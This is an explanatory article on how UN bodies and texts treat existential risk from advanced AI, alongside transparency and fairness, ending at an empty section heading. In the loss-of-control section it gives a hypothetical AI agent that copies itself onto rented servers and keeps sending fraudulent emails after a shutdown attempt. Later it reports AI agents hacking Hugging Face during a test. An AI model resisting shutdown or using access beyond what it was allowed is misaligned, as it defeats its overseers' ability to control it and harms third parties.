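# Existential risk from advanced AI in United Nations governance frameworks

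## The UN bodies involved and what existential risk means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Philosophers were writing about it by the early 2000s. In 2023, UN officials and some governments began to warn that ungoverned AI could threaten human survival. The UN's work on AI also aims to protect people from discrimination and surveillance, make companies disclose how their systems work, and widen access for countries that have little of the technology. Much of the dispute over UN policy is about how these aims fit together, particularly whether attention to a future catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

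The UN's main bodies and texts on AI are recent. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres formed the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of outside experts, to propose international arrangements. The General Assembly then passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on building countries' capacity. In September 2024 the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology that included both. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts assess evidence but do not make rules. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and,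 according to the United Nations (2026), will follow it with a comprehensive one in 2027. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a forum open to every government and to companies, academics and civil society, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A fatal car crash is personal and terminal, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal because they would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. The definition depends mainly on permanence. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style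 empire lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either, though he considered them no less horrible for that. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster, even if it killed few people. His example of an existential disaster from AI is a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing everyone.

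Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a working paper for the United Nations University, takes its definitions from the UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR. Under these definitions, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion of damage. A pathogen designed with the help of AI that killed 20 million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because more than 99 per cent of humanity would survive and could rebuild. The dollar threshold makes the category considerably broader, since a financial collapse could reach it without any deaths.

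These boundaries are less settled than the numbers suggest. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* treats existential risk as the worst case at a global scale, which is looser than extinction or permanent ruin. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds the notion unclear and asks, among other things, whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. Guterres, in a passage that heads UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue*, called for an effort to "better define and identify" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. A diplomat who uses the word "existential" may therefore not mean extinction.

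Humans lose control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it, however much or little harm follows. For example, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools and little supervision, might copy itself onto rented servers and keep sending fraudulent emails after its developer has tried to shut it down. This would be a loss of control but far from a catastrophe. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), would cover this case because it is based on the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must be outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts disagree widely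 about how likely that is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intend.

UN discussions of large-scale harm from AI cover misuse and the gradual erosion of institutions as well as loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers all three. Novices could use AI in cyberattacks or biotechnology. No reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Synthetic media and mass persuasion could weaken the shared sense of reality that democratic decisions depend on, while a few firms and governments accumulate the most powerful systems. The Panel treats this erosion, which has no single moment of disaster, mainly as a danger to democracy. It would be existential under Bostrom's definition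 only if the damage became permanent.

### Why "ungoverned" matters

The UN usually warns that AI is dangerous if nobody governs it. The phrase "left ungoverned" appears in the Advisory Body's report in a sentence about unequal benefits that does not mention extinction. But the body's members also argued that governance must be global to avert AI arms races and a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. Their reasoning rests on incentives and applies to both companies and states.

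Leaders of major AI companies have said publicly that the technology could be extremely dangerous, yet they keep building it. Hausenloy and Dennis acknowledge that some critics suspect the warnings are a way to market powerful products or to deflect blame for misinformation and other present harms, but they think competition is a better explanation. If one developer slows down, its competitors carry on, so the cautious developer loses its place and the world is hardly safer.

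Companies in most industries have reasons to be careful because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competition also discourages caution, because rivals can get ahead while a company tests its model.

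A hypothetical game shows how this can lead two developers, A and B, to an outcome neither wants. The first to build a powerful system gets 10 points. If both take equal care, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected 5 points. If only one cuts its safety testing, that developer certainly wins. Each developer that cuts testing also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 30 points, which adds 3 points to each developer's expected loss.

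| Illustrative payoffs (not estimates) | B keeps testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −3, B: 7 |
| **A cuts testing** | A: 7, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B keeps testing, A gets 7 points by cutting tests and 5 by keeping them. If B cuts tests, A gets −1 by cutting and −3 by keeping. A does better by cutting either way, and the same is true for B, so both cut and end up with −1 each when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, because a developer that keeps testing while the other cuts gets the worst result of all. The case for governance, in simplified form, is that a penalty of more than 2 points for cutting tests solves the dilemma if it applies to both developers.

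The result depends heavily on how bad the players think the disaster would be. If they put the loss at more than 50 points instead of 30, the expected loss outweighs the gain from cutting tests, and both developers keep testing even without a regulator. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar in a fuller model of two states that either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the rivals are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. As they come to see losing control as worse, each may prefer a joint pause, but only if it trusts the other to keep to it. If they see it as worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds rest on assumed values, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,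 which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Still, the model suggests that states that want to pause but distrust each other need inspection and reassurance more than punishment. Signing a safety agreement would not be enough because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, a country can sign one and continue in secret.

The danger may also be too small to create a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that rewards speed in itself, and two players who both rush earn more per round than two who are both careful. Mutual caution becomes the better choice only when the maximum risk each player can accumulate exceeds about 13 per cent. The benefit of coming first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better by copying the leader and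 learning from its mistakes, which would reduce the incentive to cut corners.

So the race argument holds only if the danger is serious enough to make it a mistake for everyone to rush, and the players discount that danger enough to gamble anyway. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, believe both conditions hold today. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, they wrote that the race for advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated."

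### What each UN organ can do

Penalising everyone in the AI race would require an authority with the power to do so, and the Security Council is the UN organ that comes closest. The UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can order sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace. But any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The Panel notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A binding rule would therefore mainly restrain companies from these two countries, and either government could veto it.

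Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, which makes it the natural forum for countries that build no advanced AI. Its resolutions to states are recommendations, a form of soft law, meaning agreed norms without legal force. The Assembly does decide the UN's own affairs, including its budget and the creation of new bodies, which is how it could set up the Panel and the Dialogue. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, which then binds only the states that join. Hausenloy and Dennis cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a case where UN diplomacy produced lasting rules for a new technology.

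The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff but cannot command a government or a company. The Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten international peace to the Security Council. Otherwise, the Secretary-General relies on persuasion and on convening people, which is how Guterres formed the Advisory Body.

The General Assembly elects the 47 member states of the Human Rights Council. The Council reviews every country's human rights record, appoints independent experts and can launch investigations, but it cannot force a state to act on the findings. AI is relevant to its work when a system discriminates or a government uses one to watch its citizens.

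Two specialised agencies do more technical work. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, whose principles do not bind states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards, which companies generally follow by choice unless a national law or a contract requires them. The Advisory Body found that many UN entities deal with some aspect of AI but that none has a mandate to govern it comprehensively. AI companies are not members of the UN, so UN norms apply to a company only if it agrees to them voluntarily or a national government enforces them.

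### Transparency and the two meanings of fairness

The Advisory Body observed that the organisations that write AI standards have not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency".

Transparency here means disclosure that lets outsiders know how an AI system was built, tested and used, and why it decided as it did. If an algorithm rejects someone's loan application, that person needs to know why. A government worried about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, needs the developer's safety tests and some way to check them. A company can meet one of these needs without meeting the other.

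Fairness between people means that AI systems do not unjustly discriminate against individuals or groups. A credit model that gives women lower scores than men with the same finances is unfair in this sense. Fairness between countries means that states justly share AI's benefits, access to it and a say in its rules. To measure countries' say in the rules, the Advisory Body counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven wealthy countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Progress on one kind of fairness does not necessarily bring the other. A foreign-built hiring system might treat every applicant in Nairobi alike even though Kenya has no influence over its design, and a government that gains its own computing power and a seat in the negotiations can still use AI to discriminate against a minority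 at home.

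## What UN documents and speeches say about existential risk, transparency and fairness

UN officials have warned several times since June 2023 that AI could threaten human survival. Over the same period, member states negotiated four main texts on civilian AI, and none of them mentions human extinction. The usual phrase in these texts is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Existential risk seems to come up in speeches and be left out in negotiations, but not every speech mentions it. Secretary-General António Guterres used the word "existential" about AI in 2023 and 2024 but not when he addressed governments in Geneva in July 2026.

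### The texts compared

Member states negotiated five of the seven texts below. Experts serving in a personal capacity wrote the other two, so they had more freedom over the wording.

| Text and date | Legal status | Extreme risk | Transparency | Fairness between people | Fairness between countries | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | Non-binding | No mention of extinction | People should know when AI informs a decision about them | Opposes discrimination, social scoring and mass surveillance | Advanced countries owe solidarity to the least advanced | Life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, go to AI |
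| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, interim report, December 2023 | Expert advice | A qualified mention of existential risk | Stronger accountability | Governance for the benefit of all | An equitable voice for all countries | Autonomous weapons listed as a risk |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Non-binding, no vote | No mention of extinction; refers to accidents and malicious actors | Notice and explanation of automated decisions | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Help for developing countries to close digital divides | Excluded |
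| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Non-binding, no vote | No mention of extinction | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Main subject: building developing countries' capacity | Excluded |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, final report, September 2024 | Expert advice | Reports that some people fear extinction | Common standards on the origin of training data | Attention to the groups most exposed to harm | A global fund and a capacity network | A red line against autonomous targeting |
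| The Compact, September 2024 | Non-binding, consensus | No mention of extinction | "Transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" | Respect for human rights | Equal representation, especially of developing countries | Left to the Pact for the Future |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Creates two UN bodies, sets no rules for developers | No mention of extinction | A theme for the Dialogue | Human rights, a theme for the Dialogue | Closing digital divides between and within countries | Excluded |

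UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its long-term concern is that AI could unsettle people's sense of their own agency and dignity, which is different from a concern about survival. The agency has since concentrated on putting the principles into practice. At the opening of the Geneva Dialogue, UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, said it was working with more than 80 countries on laws, institutions and skills. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he also said that more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff had used UNESCO-supported training.

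The United States drafted resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as ones that are reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, respect human rights and privacy, and serve sustainable development. The definition covers much more than preventing a disaster. A system that refuses loans without giving reasons would not meet it, even if nobody could ever lose control of that system.

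The resolution lists risks that include discrimination, invasions of privacy, damage to reliable information and wider gaps between countries. Only two of the listed risks, a greater potential for accidents and worse threats from malicious actors, come near catastrophic risk. In their firmest request, member states called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

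China drafted resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with the United States among its co-sponsors. It is almost entirely about fairness between countries. It asks richer states to help poorer ones build AI capacity and calls for a business environment that does not discriminate among them.

Heads of state then adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. They promised to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI. Resolution 79/325 repeats that phrase as a theme for the Dialogue. A United Nations page on the Dialogue lists the theme under human rights, and "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems under a separate heading with the compatibility of national rules.

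References to human oversight are the closest any of these negotiated texts comes to addressing loss of control. The phrase can cover keeping the ability to shut down a powerful AI agent. It can also cover a clerk's review of an automated decision about welfare benefits, and a government can agree to it while considering only that kind of oversight.

Member states deal with military AI separately, through resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and on military AI more broadly in December 2024. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 120 states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It urged governments to finish negotiating one by 2026 and to draw a red line against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. Because military AI is handled separately, the Panel and the Dialogue do not cover some existential risks. For example, an AI system that misread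 a radar signal and helped start a nuclear war would be military, so it would fall outside the remit of both.

### How the Advisory Body treated extinction

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report in December 2023. Its press release (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023) presented the report mainly as a plan for seven governance functions, including identifying emerging risks and sharing data, computing capacity and talent. The most demanding functions were coordinating emergency responses and holding states to binding norms. In its final report nine months later, the body described these two as possible tasks for an agency that it did not recommend creating.

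Some readers of the interim report wanted much stronger language on extinction. In its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, proposed removing the "qualified mention of existential risk" and adding a paragraph saying that many experts expect AI to pose an existential threat in the coming decades. It also asked the UN advisory body to recommend a precautionary approach.

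In their final report, members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that they had spoken with people "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote cites the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The members said they did not know whether a good or a bad future was more likely, and that they had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks.

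The body's membership helps explain this caution. It included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for her research on bias in AI datasets. Both camps could accept wording that described extinction as something other people fear. The report represents what the body called a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point.

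#### Classifying risks by who could be hurt

The members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change too quickly. They sorted risks into four groups by who or what is vulnerable. Risks to individuals include discrimination, surveillance and unsafe medical advice. Risks to politics and society concern elections, trust and international security, while risks to the economy concern concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology. The environmental risks are AI's heavy use of energy, water and minerals.

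The body wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. It used children as an example. A general privacy rule might overlook that children generate a third of the data and will live with the consequences longest, but considering children first leads policymakers to impact assessments and limits on addictive design.

This method works well for harms that fall on some people more than others, but less well for extinction, which would affect everyone, because none of the four groups is humanity as a whole. The scheme also places parts of the problem in different categories, with the interaction of AI with chemical, biological and nuclear systems under individual health and safety, and terrorism and autonomous weapons under international security.

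#### What the expert survey measured

The Secretary-General's technology office surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for the body between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The office then asked the same question about 14 kinds of harm, and seven of the results appear below.

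| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI, including loss of control | 42% |
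| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The areas in the last two rows were the only two of the 14 about which fewer than half the experts expressed this level of concern. This does not mean that most of them dismissed existential risk, because the list contained no question about extinction and the period was only 18 months. Someone who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully answer "not concerned".

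Another limit of the survey is that the office invited experts from its own contacts and the body's, and half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States. Experts from outside that group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it (an average of 3.28 compared with 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5), although critics often describe loss of control as a preoccupation of rich countries. Experts from outside the group were also more worried about most of the other harms, including discrimination. In response to an open-ended question about who was likely to be hurt, 46 of the 188 experts who gave a usable answer named the global South.

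#### Why the body did not recommend an agency

Guterres had asked the body to consider a new international agency for AI. Its members concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also limited their proposals to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. They recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the new panel and dialogue.

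The members also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a good model. Its inspectors track specific materials that are expensive to process and hard to hide, and states control much of the supply. In return for accepting inspections, countries receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. AI is cheaper to turn into a weapon and easier to hide, and private companies hold much of the most powerful technology.

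They did list developments that might change their minds, including the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and check that states met their obligations.

The members acknowledged that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late, yet they proposed to wait while experts watched for signs of danger. They also left any decision to start formal negotiations to member states. The Panel's later finding about the lack of reliable control methods is relevant to the first trigger, but it doesn't settle whether that trigger has been met, because "prospect" could mean a system expected next year or one that researchers can only imagine.

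### What Guterres and Türk have said

Guterres first raised existential risk from AI in June 2023, when he told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity" comparable to nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously (quoted in *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?*). At the same press conference, he said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA but noted that only member states could create one.

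He went further in January 2024, giving his own judgement this time, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that climate change and the development of AI without guardrails were "serious, even existential threats". In the same speech he criticised powerful technology companies for disregarding human rights and privacy, and repeated a warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI would probably worsen inequality.

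By 2026 Guterres was talking more about power. At India's AI summit that year, he argued that AI's future could not be decided "by a handful of countries" or left to a few billionaires, in remarks recorded in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He didn't use the word "existential" when he opened the Geneva Dialogue on 6 July, but he came close to the idea. He warned that some lines, "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and suggested that people alive today may be the last who can set the terms on which humanity and machines coexist.

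Guterres gave governments four priorities in Geneva:

- **Safety.** He wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system a child can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to a real person.
- **Human rights.** He called for red lines against AI that entrenches discrimination, and for humans to make the final decision in justice, healthcare and policing.
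- **Capacity.** He compared private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, with public funding for developing countries' AI capacity, which he called "a rounding error". He promised proposals for a global fund.
- **Transparency.** He asked AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land their systems use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

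The fourth item concerns only AI's environmental footprint. A company could publish its exact water consumption and still keep its safety tests secret. Guterres did ask for methods of verifying risks, but he listed them under safety.

News coverage made Guterres's speech sound closer to his earlier warnings than it was. In *'Will humanity shape AI or let it shape us?'*, Louis (2026) reported that he had asked an "existential question", whether people would shape AI's transformation of the world or be shaped by it, but "existential" was Louis's word.

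On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (Reuters, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). He said he would press companies over the following days to reduce the risks. Raja (2026), in *UN*, quotes him calling for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI's safety and security "before it is too late".

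Türk linked the risk of extinction to corporate power. In the same speech, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, he complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. He asked why governments had done so little when nearly everyone agreed that AI needed governing, and argued that delay helped only the technology companies, their owners and those who enable them. He offered little evidence for existential risk beyond the concerns of people in the industry, which Guterres had also relied on three years earlier.

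### The Security Council and national leaders

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly. Guterres told members that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, because people had not found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not want the technology to become a "runaway wild horse". Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

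At later meetings Guterres focused on who decides when to use force. He told the Council in December 2024 that humanity's fate must never depend on the "black box" of an algorithm, and he made a similar point in September 2025, when South Korea's president chaired a debate. Both remarks are about survival in a sense, but the danger he described was a government handing decisions to a machine, rather than a machine escaping its developers. The first three meetings produced no resolution.

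AI companies gave the briefing on 23 September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In one such incident that summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

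The General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders took place the same week. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. In his farewell address the next day, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI development and warned again about autonomous weapons. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

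Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in showing that leaders share its alarm, so his account calls for some caution. Even so, he does not attribute the word "existential" to any of them. He says they called for action against "catastrophic risks", but that phrase is his own. The requests he reports concern control and speed. A government that fears extinction could support either request, and so could one that fears more hacking.

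### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The Dialogue's stated purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, was to discuss cooperation and share best practices in order to support development and close digital divides. It was not designed to produce a treaty. Attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

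The leaders of the two new UN bodies stressed different concerns before the meeting began. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The Dialogue's co-chairs, ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, talked mainly about countries falling behind. Tammsaar reported that developing countries feared they might never catch up. He also worried about AI in the wrong hands, but his examples were propaganda and damage to democracy.

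Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, raised both kinds of concern when she spoke in Geneva. She presented three examples as current dangers: a translation system that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia; a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot; and an AI model that had found a flaw in a highly secure operating system, an ability that defenders and attackers could both use.

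The main product of the meeting was a summary by the co-chairs. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
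3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

The list of areas does not mention extinction, loss of control, catastrophic risk or disclosure by AI companies. It also omits the common baselines for frontier systems that Guterres had requested, although a United Nations transcript shows that Rebecca Finlay, a session co-chair, recalled his request with approval on the second day. Fairness between countries is the main theme of the second area and also appears in the others.

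Civil society groups wanted firmer results. Five coalitions prepared a joint report, which the Global Network Initiative published as the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the coalitions asked the co-chairs to include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and lethal AI. They also wanted to prohibit AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Groups that work mainly on human rights thus listed a catastrophic risk alongside surveillance, and they cited resolution 78/265 in support. None of these prohibitions appears in the four areas of convergence.

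### Why the negotiated texts use milder words

Guterres called AI an existential threat in January 2024. Two months later the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which contains no such language, so timing does not explain the difference between the speeches and the resolution. On the day of the vote, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, told the Assembly that its members had chosen to "govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", but the text she was presenting concerned development, human rights and digital divides.

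In the second paragraph of the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The Compact is an annex to the Pact, so governments accepted the idea of existential risk in general terms on the same day that they left it out of their commitments on AI.

A better explanation begins with the Assembly's adoption of the main AI texts without a vote, which required wording that almost no government would strongly oppose. US officials told reporters in March 2024 that the talks on resolution 78/265 had included China, Russia and Cuba and had sometimes been heated. They said the result balanced promoting development with protecting human rights, and did not include extinction in their description of that balance.

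The sponsors' choice of subject also mattered. The United States wrote a resolution about AI for sustainable development, and China followed with one about capacity-building. Most member states have no frontier AI company and need computing power, skills and investment, so they stood to gain from both. Supporting a resolution about extinction would have meant supporting restrictions on a technology that many of them were still trying to obtain.

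The vocabulary then stayed in place because UN negotiators often reuse phrases that governments have already agreed to. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" was in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI before the United States brought it to the Assembly. It was in the Compact by September 2024 and in resolution 79/325 by August 2025. The phrase therefore began as American policy language and was not invented at the UN to soften a warning about extinction.

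Expert bodies also tend towards moderate positions. At the launch of the Panel's report, Ressa explained that 40 people who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, according to a United Nations transcript. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports her own view that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high".

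These reasons are partly inference. Governments negotiate most Assembly resolutions in closed informal meetings, and the public statements do not show whether other delegations rejected the word "existential" or nobody proposed it.

Negotiated language can be stronger when the group is smaller and the subject is narrower. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States both signed. The meeting was about the safety of the most advanced models, so the warning didn't have to fit into a text on development. The 22 countries that endorsed human control in September 2026 had also formed their own group, so they didn't need agreement from the other 171 member states.

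## The view that preventing human extinction should come first

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI deal with discrimination, access and development, and none mentions extinction. Some scientists, lawyers and campaigners think preventing extinction should come first. Many of them are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. In The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, reviewed the UN's resolutions and the AI laws of the EU and China. He complained that none of them dealt with AGI, which he called "the big gorilla in the room".

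People who hold this view can also want the UN to pursue other goals. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) want governments to negotiate a safety agreement early but expect them to work on sharing AI's benefits at the same time. They want the safety agreement early because humanity has to avoid a catastrophe before it can enjoy those benefits or make lasting decisions about its future.

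### Why supporters treat extinction differently

People can correct most of the harm that AI does, at least in part. If a bank's credit model discriminates against women, a court can order the bank to change it and compensate the women affected. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contrast AI with climate change, which allows some trial and error. They think humanity may have only one chance to keep control of a system more intelligent than people.

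The danger also crosses borders. Kenya could ban every hazardous AI system and still suffer from a pathogen that someone designed with a model built in California. Cass-Beggs and colleagues conclude that governments may be unable to protect even their own citizens unless they cooperate. A country that restrains only its own companies may also fall behind its rivals, as in the race described earlier.

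Supporters want rules before anyone has proved the danger because treaties and institutions take years to set up. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, says in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) the goal is to prevent irreversible risks "before they happen". The UN's Panel calls a similar problem an "evidence dilemma". According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have enough.

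Druzin and colleagues compare this with the climate negotiations of 1991, when small island states asked for action before the science was settled. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is imperfect because scientists in 1991 already understood how greenhouse gases trap heat, whereas Druzin and colleagues accept that AI experts disagree about whether a threat to humanity exists.

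### The expected-loss argument

Even someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may have reason to prioritize preventing it. The usual argument rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and a treaty would halve that chance. The treaty would also delay some medicines that AI would have helped to discover, and 5 million people would die as a result. Governments could instead spend the same money and diplomatic effort on a health programme that would save another million people. These numbers are illustrative.

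| Expected deaths | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction | 80 million | 40 million |
| From delayed medicines | 0 | 5 million |
| From giving up the health programme | 0 | 1 million |
| **Total** | **80 million** | **46 million** |

In expectation, the treaty saves a net 34 million lives, although there is a 99.5 per cent chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If it always halves the risk, it saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, whenever the original risk is above 0.15 per cent, or about one in 670.

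The result also depends on how well the treaty works. If it reduced the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation but lose 6 million. Supporters therefore have to show both that the danger is serious and that their proposals would reduce it substantially.

#### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

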